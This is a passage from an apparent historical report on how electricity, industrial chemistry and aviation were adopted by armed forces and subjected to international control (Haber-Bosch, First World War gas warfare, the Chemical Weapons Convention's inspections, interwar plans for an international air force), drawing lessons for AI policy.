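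The military uses of electricity were far more varied, and more mundane, than the electrical weapons that contemporaries mostly imagined. In 1911 an American magazine, *Technical World*, predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. In practice, armed forces used searchlights to guard harbours against night attack, electric circuits to fire guns, and telephones and radio to carry orders. The dreadnought, the dominant battleship of the years before 1914, used electrical communications and range-finding to aim its heavy guns from a central position. Radio also gave navies new ways to disrupt and track their enemies. Russian forces jammed Japanese naval signals in 1904, and in the First World War British listeners tracked German vessels by their transmissions.

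Electricity's effect on weapons production is plausible but harder to isolate. Electric factories could mass-produce standardised weapons, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had more people, more raw materials and factories that were safer from attack. The comparison shows that industrial strength mattered in war, but not how much of that strength came from electricity.

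Ding and Dafoe trace individual inventions to show how long armed forces took to adopt them. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet carried radio by 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide network. The United States Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing their authority aboard ship. Some of the other dates are less convincing. British ships had electrically fired guns in the early 1870s, before the 1886 motor that Ding and Dafoe list as the enabling invention, so the length of that delay depends on the starting date chosen. They also cite the German air force, which had full radio equipment only in 1938, but Germany had openly rebuilt that air force just three years earlier, after a treaty ban.

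The evidence that armies depended on civilian industry is stronger. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the United States Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts even as commercial suppliers moved to alternating current, but then switched too because separate systems cost too much. In Britain, Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription. Among those who argued that their civilian work served the country better, electrical workers far outnumbered chemical or steel workers.

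Their main test compares Britain with Russia. Russia did not match Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and its electrical industry relied on imported transformers and instruments. The Russian army sponsored research and trained specialists, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to study its electric mines. But the army still entered the war in 1914 with very poor communications. One of the two Russian armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones, and German commanders learned its marching orders from poorly protected messages. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans captured about 100,000 of its soldiers.

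General poverty or a conservative military culture might explain this failure just as well. Ding and Dafoe tested these explanations by looking at submarines, a new technology of the same period with few civilian uses. Russia had 18 modern submarines before the war and in 1912 launched the first submarine that could lay mines. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there during the war. Since Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment, they conclude that its weak electrical industry explains the failure.

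The comparison is ingenious, but it covers only one pair of countries and does not fully isolate the cause. Tannenberg was an army failure and submarines belonged to the navy, so differences between the two services could explain part of the contrast. Russian submarines also suffered from the country's electrical weakness, because their diesel-electric engines came from Germany.

Ding and Dafoe draw three predictions for AI from this history, while warning that electricity had nothing like the autonomy of some AI systems. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons. They expect the main effects to take decades, possibly until around the 2050s if AI spreads at electricity's pace, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. However, they note evidence that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity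 sooner than the last, and whether AI is spreading as slowly as electricity did is disputed. They also expect the advantage to go to armed forces that can draw on many ordinary AI engineers, which could reinforce the lead of countries that are already strong.

### Inventing first or spreading best

Ding turned the argument about armies into a theory of national power in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if others invented it. Many scholars had held that a country rises by dominating a few new industries, or leading sectors, soon after their founding inventions. A government that believes in leading sectors pays for star scientists and breakthroughs, while one that believes in diffusion trains large numbers of competent engineers.

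The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review, describes three historical cases from the work it reviews. Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands decades after the famous textile inventions, through gradual mechanisation and a large supply of mechanics. The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 by spreading techniques such as interchangeable parts across many industries. Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

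Electricity can explain little of America's rise, which was complete by 1914. It supplied only a quarter of factory driving power in 1909, and its large productivity gains came in the 1920s. Ding's account of that rise relies heavily on the spread of machine tools.

The sharpest criticism of Ding's theory comes from Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, in the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). He accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but objects that the theory works only in hindsight. He argues that a government cannot prepare to spread a general-purpose technology if nobody can identify one in advance, and that green energy might turn out to have wider uses than AI. He adds that the rewards take decades to arrive, longer than any politician's career, and that the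 book ignores the people who lose from a new technology and may block it.

In the same roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue that the theory cannot be proved wrong if a country's training system counts as effective because the technology spread there. They want Ding to say in advance which institutions should work. They also ask whether diffusion causes national ambition or follows from it. David Kang, also in the roundtable, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States. If he is right, Japan's failure to do so is weaker evidence about diffusion.

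Ding's book partly concedes the objection about hindsight by acknowledging that technological forecasting is speculative. His partial answer is to look for early signs in patents and job advertisements, as he does for AI. He recommends that governments spend on broad engineering education and on adoption by ordinary firms, which they can do before they are certain which technology will succeed. This does not answer Drezner's point about politics, since training engineers does little about the groups that stand to lose.

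### Insurers, utilities and public regulators

Electricity could burn down a building or kill a person who touched a wire. Fire insurers had money at stake, so they issued rules for safe wiring, and electrical textbooks reprinted extracts. In 1897 insurers, engineers and manufacturers in the United States agreed on a National Electrical Code, which many cities later adopted as local law. Insurers could also reward safer designs. Devine found that many manufacturers paid lower fire premiums after installing group drive, because they no longer needed holes in walls and floors for belts. These measures controlled how the technology behaved, and they were practical because an inspector could see a bad connection and an electrician could fix it.

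Technical standards came largely from the market. After the first stage of the Niagara Falls power station opened in 1895, electricity companies increasingly supplied alternating current, which gave manufacturers a reason to buy motors that ran on it.

Control over electricity suppliers moved to higher levels of government as networks grew. Cities and towns had regulated the first electricity companies, but long-distance lines soon crossed their boundaries. North Carolina placed its power companies under a state commission in 1913, according to NCpedia's *Electric Power*. David and Wright argue that changes of this kind let companies largely escape municipal control and helped bring investment into large regional networks. The shift probably sped up the spread of electricity, though it also left local governments with less power over the companies that served them.

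Britain kept many small suppliers for longer. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright see this as the advantage of a follower, which could adopt a mature system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

Private power companies left large areas unserved where customers were few. Only about 10 per cent of American farms had electricity in 1930, and the federal government later created the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Rural Electrification Administration.

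None of these measures aimed to keep electricity out of war. A ban would have been very hard to write, since the same generators and telephones served forts, ships, factories and homes. During the First World War, the War Industries Board, which directed American wartime production, limited civilian electricity use in key industrial centres so that arms factories would have enough power.

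## The chemical industry in war and peace, 1909–1997

Although governments made little attempt to keep railways or electricity out of war, they agreed to restrict poison gas in 1899, before any army had used it on a large scale. They tried again several times in the following century. But the chemists and factories that supplied farms, textile mills and hospitals could also supply an army, so a ban on the weapon left most of the means of making it in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was the first of these agreements to open ordinary factories in all its member countries to international inspectors.

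### Nitrogen for fields and shells

Crops need nitrogen to grow, and the main military explosives of 1914 all contained it. Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but its nitrogen atoms are bound in pairs that most plants cannot use. Before the First World War, farmers and explosives makers got usable nitrogen mainly from sodium nitrate (Chile saltpetre) from the Chilean desert and from ammonia, a by-product of turning coal into gas and coke.

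In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways. Heat speeds it up but also breaks the ammonia down, while high pressure favours ammonia. Haber therefore passed the gases over a catalyst at very high pressure, drew off the little ammonia that formed and sent the rest round again. Carl Bosch led the team at the chemical company BASF that turned this into an industrial process. BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* dates the first factory, at Oppau on the Rhine, to 1913. The factory made about 600 tons of ammonia a month in its first year.

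Combining ammonia with sulphuric acid produces ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser. To make explosives, a factory instead reacts the ammonia with oxygen over a catalyst:

4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

The nitric oxide (NO) takes up more oxygen and dissolves in water to form nitric acid. Nitric acid turns toluene, a product of coal tar, into TNT. It also combines with more ammonia to make ammonium nitrate, which farmers spread on fields and armies packed into shells.

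Germany used about 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, of which 52 per cent came from Chile and less than 2 per cent from the Haber-Bosch process. Its army and chemical companies had expected a short war and badly underestimated how much nitrogen they would need. In November 1914 explosives alone required 20,000 tons of sodium nitrate, but Haber thought the country had about 14,000 tons left, including stocks captured at Antwerp. On 8 December the Royal Navy destroyed most of a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and the British blockade kept Chilean nitrate out of Germany for the rest of the war.

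The German government offered BASF a subsidy of six million marks to expand, and Oppau stopped making fertiliser late in 1914. By January 1916 it was producing 80 tons of ammonia a day, four times as much as before the expansion. That May, BASF began building a second, much larger works at Leuna, near Merseburg, which opened in 1917. In September 1916 the army's high command demanded that the government cut agriculture's share of nitrogen to help make 14,000 tons of propellant a month.

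After the war, British officers credited much of Germany's ability to keep fighting to the Haber-Bosch process. *Concentrated Nitric Acid and Expansion of the Nitrogen Industry* (Travis, 2015) quotes two of them. Victor Lefebure, who had served in gas warfare, wrote that the process "undoubtedly saved Germany in 1915". Harold Hartley, who toured German chemical factories in 1919, thought Germany probably could not have fought on after 1916 without it.

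The production figures fit Hartley's claim better than Lefebure's. In September 1916 Germany was making 8,000 tons of ammonia a month in coke ovens, 5,000 tons at Oppau and 4,700 tons by the cyanamide process, which involved heating calcium carbide in nitrogen and treating the product with steam. Oppau therefore supplied 28 per cent of the total two years into the war. The blockade made nitrogen from the air a military necessity, but Germany relied on several processes during those two years.

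### From dyes to poison gas

A handful of German companies made almost 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes in 1914. They also made medicines, and the largest companies together employed about a thousand chemists to create and test new compounds. Several of their ordinary products were poisonous. Chlorine disinfected drinking water and was an ingredient of bleach. Chemists needed phosgene to make several dyes. Hoechst sold arsenic compounds as the first effective drugs for syphilis, and related compounds later went into gas shells. BASF made thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, from a chemical that it already produced for indigo dye.

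In August 1914 the dye companies refused a request from the Prussian war ministry to produce explosives, because their plants lacked the safeguards that insurers required. Germany then banned dye exports and the British blockade cut off most foreign customers, so the companies looked for ways to use their idle equipment. By October both Bayer and Hoechst were testing irritants for use in artillery shells. The army fired about 3,000 of these shells near Neuve Chapelle on 27 October, with hardly any effect.

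*One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017) reports that the German military was worried about running out of explosives, and that industry wanted to sell its by-products as weapons. Haber proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it. The method required no shell casings, which were scarce, and Germany had plenty of chlorine. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders along a six-kilometre front and released about 150 tons of gas. It killed about 1,000 people and injured about 4,000. French and Algerian soldiers fled, but the German command had treated the attack largely as a diversion and had no reserves ready to advance through the gap.

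The Allies began their own gas programmes within months. France had bought its chlorine from Germany before the war and had lost much of its chemical industry to the invasion. In July 1915 it put research, production and supply under one service, and by 1917 it had built ten chlorine plants. Its gunners surprised the Germans with phosgene shells at Verdun in February 1916.

Britain made about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and its army took two months to find a supplier. At Loos on 25 September 1915, British troops released chlorine in almost still air. Some of it lingered around their own trenches, and over three days British gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven. By the end of the war, Britain had 70 factories working on gas.

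Gas warfare drew scientists and companies into military work on a new scale. Friedrich and colleagues count about 1,000 scientists in the German programme by 1918, 150 of them from Haber's institute in Berlin. Charles Flandin studied the European gas services for the United States in 1917, and his report, quoted in the history of science magazine Distillations, advised that a gas service should be "less military than industrial". But the Americans had poor results with private suppliers, so the army built its own complex, Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland.

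The Germans introduced mustard gas in July 1917. It burned skin through clothing, so a gas mask gave only partial protection, and it stayed on the ground for days. France could not use its own mustard gas until June 1918, and Britain could not until September. By the armistice the United States could make 900 tons a month and planned to reach 4,000 tons by January 1919. Germany had made less than 8,000 tons in the whole war.

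The warring countries produced more than 124,000 tons of gas, according to an article by Fitzgerald that Roads to the Great War (2023) republished. They used about 2 million tons of high explosives. The usual estimate is 1.3 million gas casualties, including about 90,000 deaths, but more than half of those deaths were Russian and the Russian figures are disputed. British records are better, and they show that casualty clearing stations admitted 160,970 gas cases between July 1917 and November 1918, of whom just over 1 per cent died. Gas won no campaign, and historians still argue over whether it was a failure or a useful way to exhaust an enemy who had to fight in masks.

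### The Hague rules, Versailles and seized patents

Signatories of the 1899 Hague Declaration promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. A further convention in 1907 prohibited poison and poisoned weapons. Neither agreement provided for inspections or limited what a chemical company could make. According to Friedrich and colleagues, those responsible for gas warfare later argued that the rules did not cover gas from fixed cylinders and that military necessity could excuse a violation. By 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas in artillery shells, so the distinction between cylinders and projectiles no longer mattered.

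The 1919 Treaty of Versailles, aimed at Germany alone, prohibited the country from making or importing poison gas and required it to tell the Allies how it had made its gases and explosives. Hartley reported that "every chemical factory must be regarded as a potential arsenal", but the Allies could not close them all. Bosch took part in the negotiations for BASF. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, he fended off a French proposal to shut Oppau and Leuna by warning of famine, and in exchange let France use the ammonia patent. In 1921 a store of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Oppau, killing 599 people and injuring more than 2,000, according to heise online.

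The United States tried to break Germany's lead by taking its patents. The government used a wartime law to seize about 4,500 German chemical patents, and in 1919 it sold them for roughly $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a body set up by the American industry, which licensed them to American companies. The patents were less useful than the buyers had hoped because German companies had often left out details that manufacturers needed. Ammonia technology spread anyway. Travis explains in *First Steps* that the industry grew around the world after the war using processes from Britain, Italy and France. The Allies thus weakened Germany's control over who could make these chemicals, but they did so by enabling more countries to make them.

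Some people welcomed this result. Lefebure argued in *The Riddle of the Rhine* that a country needed either a strong organic chemical industry or a large and costly gas warfare establishment. He had a personal interest in the first option because he had joined the British Dyestuffs Corporation in 1919. The Chemical Foundation also sponsored an American version of his book. His technical point was still sound because the war had shown how quickly dye works could supply an army.

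### The Geneva Protocol and its gaps

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still develop, make and store them, and the Protocol included no inspections. Many governments reserved the right to use gas against any state that used it first or had not joined, so for them the Protocol was in effect a promise not to start a gas war. The United States signed it, but the chemical industry and the army's gas service lobbied against it, and the Senate did not approve it. The country became a party only in 1975.

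Italy had already joined the Geneva Protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. The main powers in Europe built up large stocks of chemical weapons during the Second World War but did not use them on each other, probably more from fear of retaliation than respect for the Protocol. Iraq, also a party to the Protocol, used gas against Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands in Halabja in 1988.

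Chemical companies continued to find new poisons while looking for something else. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while developing insecticides for IG Farben, a company formed by the merger of BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and others. The German army had thousands of tons of tabun by 1945. During the war the SS murdered about a million people, most of them Jews, with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide already on the market.

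### How the Chemical Weapons Convention inspects industry

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. All but a few states have joined. The convention prohibits making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply.

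The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or research into protection, and holds it in types and quantities suited to that use. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine, even though the Convention bans armies from using it in bombs. The definition also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules and sets reporting rules based on how dangerous each chemical is and how much industry uses it.

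| Category | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main reporting threshold, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very few, mainly medical and protective research | Almost any production; each country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks, textile dyeing | 1 tonne for most chemicals, less for a few |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other bulk products | 30 tonnes |
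| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of industrial compounds | Most of the organic chemical industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The last category exists because a plant that makes a harmless phosphorus compound may have equipment suited to making nerve agents. Plants that produce only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt from it.

Companies report first to their own government. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that the British authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year. Anyone in Britain who wants to make, keep or use the most toxic chemicals also needs a licence.

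Each government then sends declarations to the OPCW. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers what sites did in those years and what they expected to do in 2026. Governments must declare planned Schedule 1 production before the year begins, and the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) tracked those plans in October 2025. Inspectors can therefore compare a plant's work with both its forecast and its later report.

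The OPCW has generally planned 241 routine industry inspections a year. It gives 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and five days' notice for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites. Inspectors tour the plant, check its equipment and records against the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples. Companies can protect trade secrets, and inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. Like nuclear safeguards, these visits depend heavily on what governments have declared.

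The Convention provides challenge inspections for suspected cheating at undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. The state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to some rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence to justify the request, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

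### Destroyed stockpiles and known violations

The Convention's largest achievement is the destruction of old stockpiles. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, gives the declared world total as 72,304 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well past the final deadline of 2012.

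Japan has not finished destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. Chinese diplomats say it has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Armed forces and intelligence services have committed the gravest violations, and routine visits to chemical companies are unlikely to expose these. On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with nerve agent at Ghouta, near Damascus. A November 2026 report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat gives a death toll of more than 1,400 civilians. Syria joined the Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up the stocks it declared. International investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine.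 Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules because so much ordinary industry depends on it.

Inspectors worked in Syria for years under Bashar al-Assad's government but could not establish what weapons it had kept. The full extent of the concealment began to emerge only after the government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but an official quoted in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* told the Security Council that more than 100 others might have been involved. With the new government's help, the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May 2026, and in August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

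Britain considers Russia the greatest threat to the Convention. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero accused Russian operatives of using the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018, in an attack that led to Dawn Sturgess's death. It also said that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related agent in 2020 and very probably killed with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Russia denies responsibility. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Novichok-type agents in the 2018 and 2020 cases, and in 2019 members voted to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

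In the same statement, Britain accuses Russian troops of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Convention lets police use tear gas but prohibits it as a method of warfare. Ukraine published an investigation in November 2026, and Britain wants the OPCW to determine for itself who was responsible. Britain has also asked Sudan to investigate allegations of chemical attacks there and share the results with the OPCW.

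## Aviation and its failed international control, 1903–1944

Orville and Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Ohio, made the first sustained flights in a powered aeroplane in December 1903. They paid for the work themselves, but armies soon became important customers, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. After the First World War, governments tried to interest whole populations in flying, far more deliberately than they had promoted railways or electricity. In the same years they debated handing their bombers, and even their airlines, to an international body, but they never did so.

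Attempts to ban aerial bombing began before aeroplanes existed. A declaration at The Hague in 1899 prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. France, Germany and Russia were among the powers that declined to renew the ban in 1907. Bombing by German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

### The Versailles ban and German gliding

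The 1919 Treaty of Versailles dissolved Germany's air force, made the country destroy or surrender its military aircraft and banned it from building new ones. The ban did not cover gliders. *We must learn from Germany* (Melzer, 2014) describes how enthusiasts gathered in the Rhön hills of central Germany and learned to stay up for hours. They first used the wind that rises against a slope, then found that they could climb by circling in columns of warm air, which let them fly several hundred kilometres. Their work advanced aeronautical science and stimulated military aviation, which the Allies had wanted to suppress.

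The Allies let Germany build civil aircraft again in 1922, but limited their performance. Until 1925, according to Victoria Taylor's *Fledglings of the Third Reich* (2019), a single-seat aeroplane could have no more than 60 horsepower, fly no faster than 170 kilometres an hour and climb no higher than 4,000 metres. Because these limits applied to performance, a builder could not escape them by calling a fighter a sports plane. But they also held back commercial flying. Germany retaliated by restricting foreign aircraft from landing and refuelling at important airports, as *Castles in the Air*, a history of German civil defence, explains, and it won back its commercial aviation in the Paris Air Agreement of 1926. The military ban formally remained, but German pilots trained secretly in the Soviet Union until 1933, and in March 1935 Adolf Hitler's government announced its new air force, the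 Luftwaffe.

By 1932 the German gliding association had more than 60,000 active members, according to an American account on the website Lone Sentry. History News Network's *Airmindedness*, a reading list on public enthusiasm for flying, describes gliding as a way to express hostility to the Treaty of Versailles. The Nazi government merged the private flying clubs into one association in 1933 and replaced it in 1937 with the National Socialist Flyers Corps. Hermann Göring, the aviation minister, wanted Germans to become a "nation of flyers".

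The corps had openly military aims. It gave young men basic training before they joined the Luftwaffe, kept reservists in practice and controlled all air sports. Boys aged 14 to 18 built model aircraft and flew gliders in a branch of the Hitler Youth, and many then joined the corps. The first gliding test required a solo flight of only 30 seconds, and the third required five minutes without losing height, followed by an oral examination. Historians do not know how many members the corps had. Victoria Taylor considers the corps a crucial source of keen recruits, though the quality of its training varied. The Luftwaffe did not formally recognise its pilot licences, and after 1939 the war drew away many of its best instructors.

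Japan copied this system closely. In 1935 its army wanted the German glider pilot Wolf Hirth as an instructor, but because Japan had fought on the Allied side, the Versailles treaty barred it from hiring Germans for military training. Two newspapers therefore invited him as a civilian, and the army paid. Melzer reports that by 1942 about 700 of Japan's 2,000 secondary schools for young men taught gliding. More than ten million schoolchildren were building model aeroplanes, an activity the education ministry had made a compulsory subject.

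### The Soviet air societies

The Soviet campaign began with an appeal for money. In a 1923 poster, reproduced in Palmer's *Dictatorship of the air*, the Society of Friends of the Air Fleet told readers that one kopeck from each of the country's 130 million citizens would buy fifty aeroplanes. The society claimed a million members by 1925 and wanted three million by July of that year. Its successor, Osoaviakhim, founded in 1927, combined aviation with chemical defence and rifle training. Odom (1974), in *The Soviet Volunteers*, calls it the largest mass voluntary association in the Soviet Union before the Second World War. Through it, the state could give civilians elementary military and technical training.

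Such training rarely involved flying. In February 1936 Soviet officials said that a million civilians had passed tests in air and chemical defence and that 400,000 had jumped from parachute towers, according to *Soviet Training* (1936) in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian. Two months later the newspaper's *Soviet Airmen* (1936) reported that the Communist youth movement had produced 3,500 reserve pilots and planned to train 8,000 more that year.

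Local records show the same imbalance. Kalinin (2025) studied Osoaviakhim in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia, where membership rose from 42,945 in January 1938 to 144,800 three years later. In 1940 the regional organisation awarded 58,000 basic badges in air and chemical defence but trained only 265 pilots, against a target of 407. Its leaders complained that the flying clubs struggled to fill classes because young men showed little interest. In 1941, however, the clubs trained 713 pilots. Although membership totals in the millions are good evidence of the state's reach, they are therefore poor evidence of popular enthusiasm or flying skill.

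### Public campaigns in Britain and the United States

British campaigns relied more on spectators than on members. The Royal Air Force held an annual display at Hendon, near London, from 1920 to 1937. Holman's *The meaning of Hendon* describes the 1927 show, in which fighters intercepted two squadrons of "hostile" bombers on their way to the capital. At the British Empire Exhibition of 1924–25, audiences watched bombers destroy a model of Westminster, then saw the attack repeated with anti-aircraft guns and British aircraft driving the bombers off. According to *'The Abbey in Ruins and Ablaze'*, a study of the exhibition, the performance made the case for a standing air force. Organised training for young civilians came late, in 1938, when the Air League, a pressure group, founded a cadet corps and the government began subsidising flying lessons.

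American promoters presented flying mainly as transport and adventure. After Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in 1927, a fund set up by the Guggenheim family paid for him to tour all 48 states and promote commercial aviation. The federal government became more involved in December 1938, when President Franklin Roosevelt announced a plan to teach 20,000 college students a year to fly. The resulting Civilian Pilot Training Program had taught about 435,000 people by 1944. Its supporters said it would benefit private flying, but it also gave the United States a reserve of pilots before the country entered the war.

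### Airliners as bombers

British fears of attack extended to passenger aircraft. Holman (2013), in *The shadow of the airliner*, traces the idea of the "commercial bomber" to the later part of the First World War. Germany had a successful civil aviation industry, so if an airline could quickly arm its fleet, Germany could threaten London without an air force.

The aircraft of 1919 made this seem reasonable. Some of the first airlines flew converted British bombers, and the French Farman Goliath, designed as a bomber, became an airliner and later served as a bomber. Both jobs required a large, slow biplane that could lift a heavy load.

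Airliners were hard to turn into bombers, and Holman calls the commercial bomber "a mirage". Mechanics had to fit bomb racks, release gear, a bombsight and a position for the bomb aimer. They had to hang the bombs near the aircraft's centre of gravity so that dropping them would not upset its balance. The aircraft also needed guns, and its crew had to learn to find and hit a target, often at night. A well-organised air force could do all this, but it would get a mediocre bomber, and the preparations would be hard to hide.

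The best evidence against that verdict is the Junkers Ju 52, a three-engined German airliner. The Luftwaffe used a military version as a stopgap bomber in the mid-1930s, and German crews bombed Spanish towns with it during the civil war. But the factory built this version with bomb bays and gun positions, and the Luftwaffe soon replaced it with faster types. By then bombers and airliners had become easier to tell apart, which arms control scholars call an increase in distinguishability. Designers were giving bombers narrow bodies, internal bomb bays and glazed noses, while airliners had wide cabins.

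The fear that airliners could be turned into bombers outlasted its technical basis because both sides in the armaments debate found it useful. Supporters of disarmament could argue that abolishing air forces would achieve little without control of the airlines too, while supporters of rearmament could cite the airlines as proof that Germany was dangerous. P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general, wanted Britain to subsidise its civil aviation as the basis for a wartime bomber fleet. Holman finds that talk of commercial bombers subsided only after 1935, when rearmament produced so many purpose-built bombers that converted airliners no longer mattered.

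### Plans for an international air force

Groves also did more than anyone to popularise the "knock-out blow". In articles for The Times in 1922, he predicted that the next war would open with thousands of aircraft attacking factories, dockyards and cities with explosives, fire and gas. Morale would collapse, and the government under attack would surrender within days or weeks. Holman (2010), in *World police for world peace*, shows how this theory combined with an older liberal belief that international law could prevent war. If bombers were irresistible, a world authority that owned them could stop any aggressor.

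Britain had used aircraft to control large colonial territories at low cost. Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), argues that this apparent success made aviation look like the only weapon that could give an international organisation "teeth". Internationalists feared the aeroplane but also admired it because it connected countries, and many thought that national rivalry had corrupted a machine suited to world government. The campaign pamphlet *Frankenstein and his Monster* blamed the threat of bombing on the "total lack of international control".

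The plans differed in how much power states would give up. In 1922 Robert Cecil, a British Conservative who had helped create the League of Nations, suggested that members earmark aircraft from their own air forces to help any member under sudden air attack. Philip Noel Baker, a professor of international relations, added in 1927 that threatened countries should prepare bases for the foreign squadrons coming to their aid. The psychologist William McDougall went much further the same year, proposing that states disband their air forces and leave a small international one that nobody could resist.

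David Davies, a Welsh philanthropist and former member of Parliament, became the most persistent British advocate of an international force. He wanted the League to command a force that would protect only contributing states and stay out of their domestic affairs. The force also had to be stronger than any possible enemy, including countries outside the League. When Davies published these principles in 1930, those countries included the United States and the Soviet Union. A force able to defeat either would have been enormous, and the League had no taxes to pay for it and no government to direct it. The idea that an international air force would be the beginning of a world state frightened some opponents and appealed to some supporters.

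### The Geneva conference, 1932–34

Governments considered these ideas seriously at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. France and Spain were among those that submitted plans for an international air force or for the internationalisation of civil aviation. In the most ambitious version, as summarised in *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021), states would keep only light aircraft and hand their bombers and large airliners to the League, which would run its own air force and airline.

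International control had unexpected supporters, including Stanley Baldwin, a former Conservative prime minister. In November 1932 he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to kill enemy women and children faster. Holman points out that historians usually remember this warning but forget that, in the same speech, Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and placing civil aviation under international control.

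Those two measures were linked because airliners could be converted into bombers. Governments that feared Germany's airlines would not give up their bombers while Germany kept its large passenger aircraft, so an agreement on weapons also had to settle who would own a growing industry. Airlines carried mail and brought national prestige, and countries with strong ones had little reason to give them up.

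Other disagreements would probably have defeated the plans anyway. France wanted a reliable guarantee of its security before it disarmed, while Germany demanded equal treatment first. Colonial air policing, which had inspired internationalists, also gave Britain a reason to keep its own bombers, and the British draft treaty of March 1933 would have banned bombing except for "police purposes" in outlying regions. Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference and the League in October 1933, and the talks lapsed the following year.

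An earlier, more modest approach also failed. Lawyers from six countries met at The Hague in 1922–23 and drafted rules to limit bombing to military targets, but governments never ratified them. The rules would have left every air force intact and relied on commanders to distinguish an arms factory from the streets around it.

### Civil defence and the casualty forecasts

Governments that expected bombers to attack cities needed civilians who could put out fires and wear gas masks. The Nazi government founded the Reichsluftschutzbund, or Reich Civil Defence League, in April 1933. That June it scattered leaflets over Berlin warning that bombs would come next. *Castles in the Air* traces the league's growth from a million members at the end of 1933 to about 15 million in 1939. Many times more Germans therefore joined the league than ever flew gliders.

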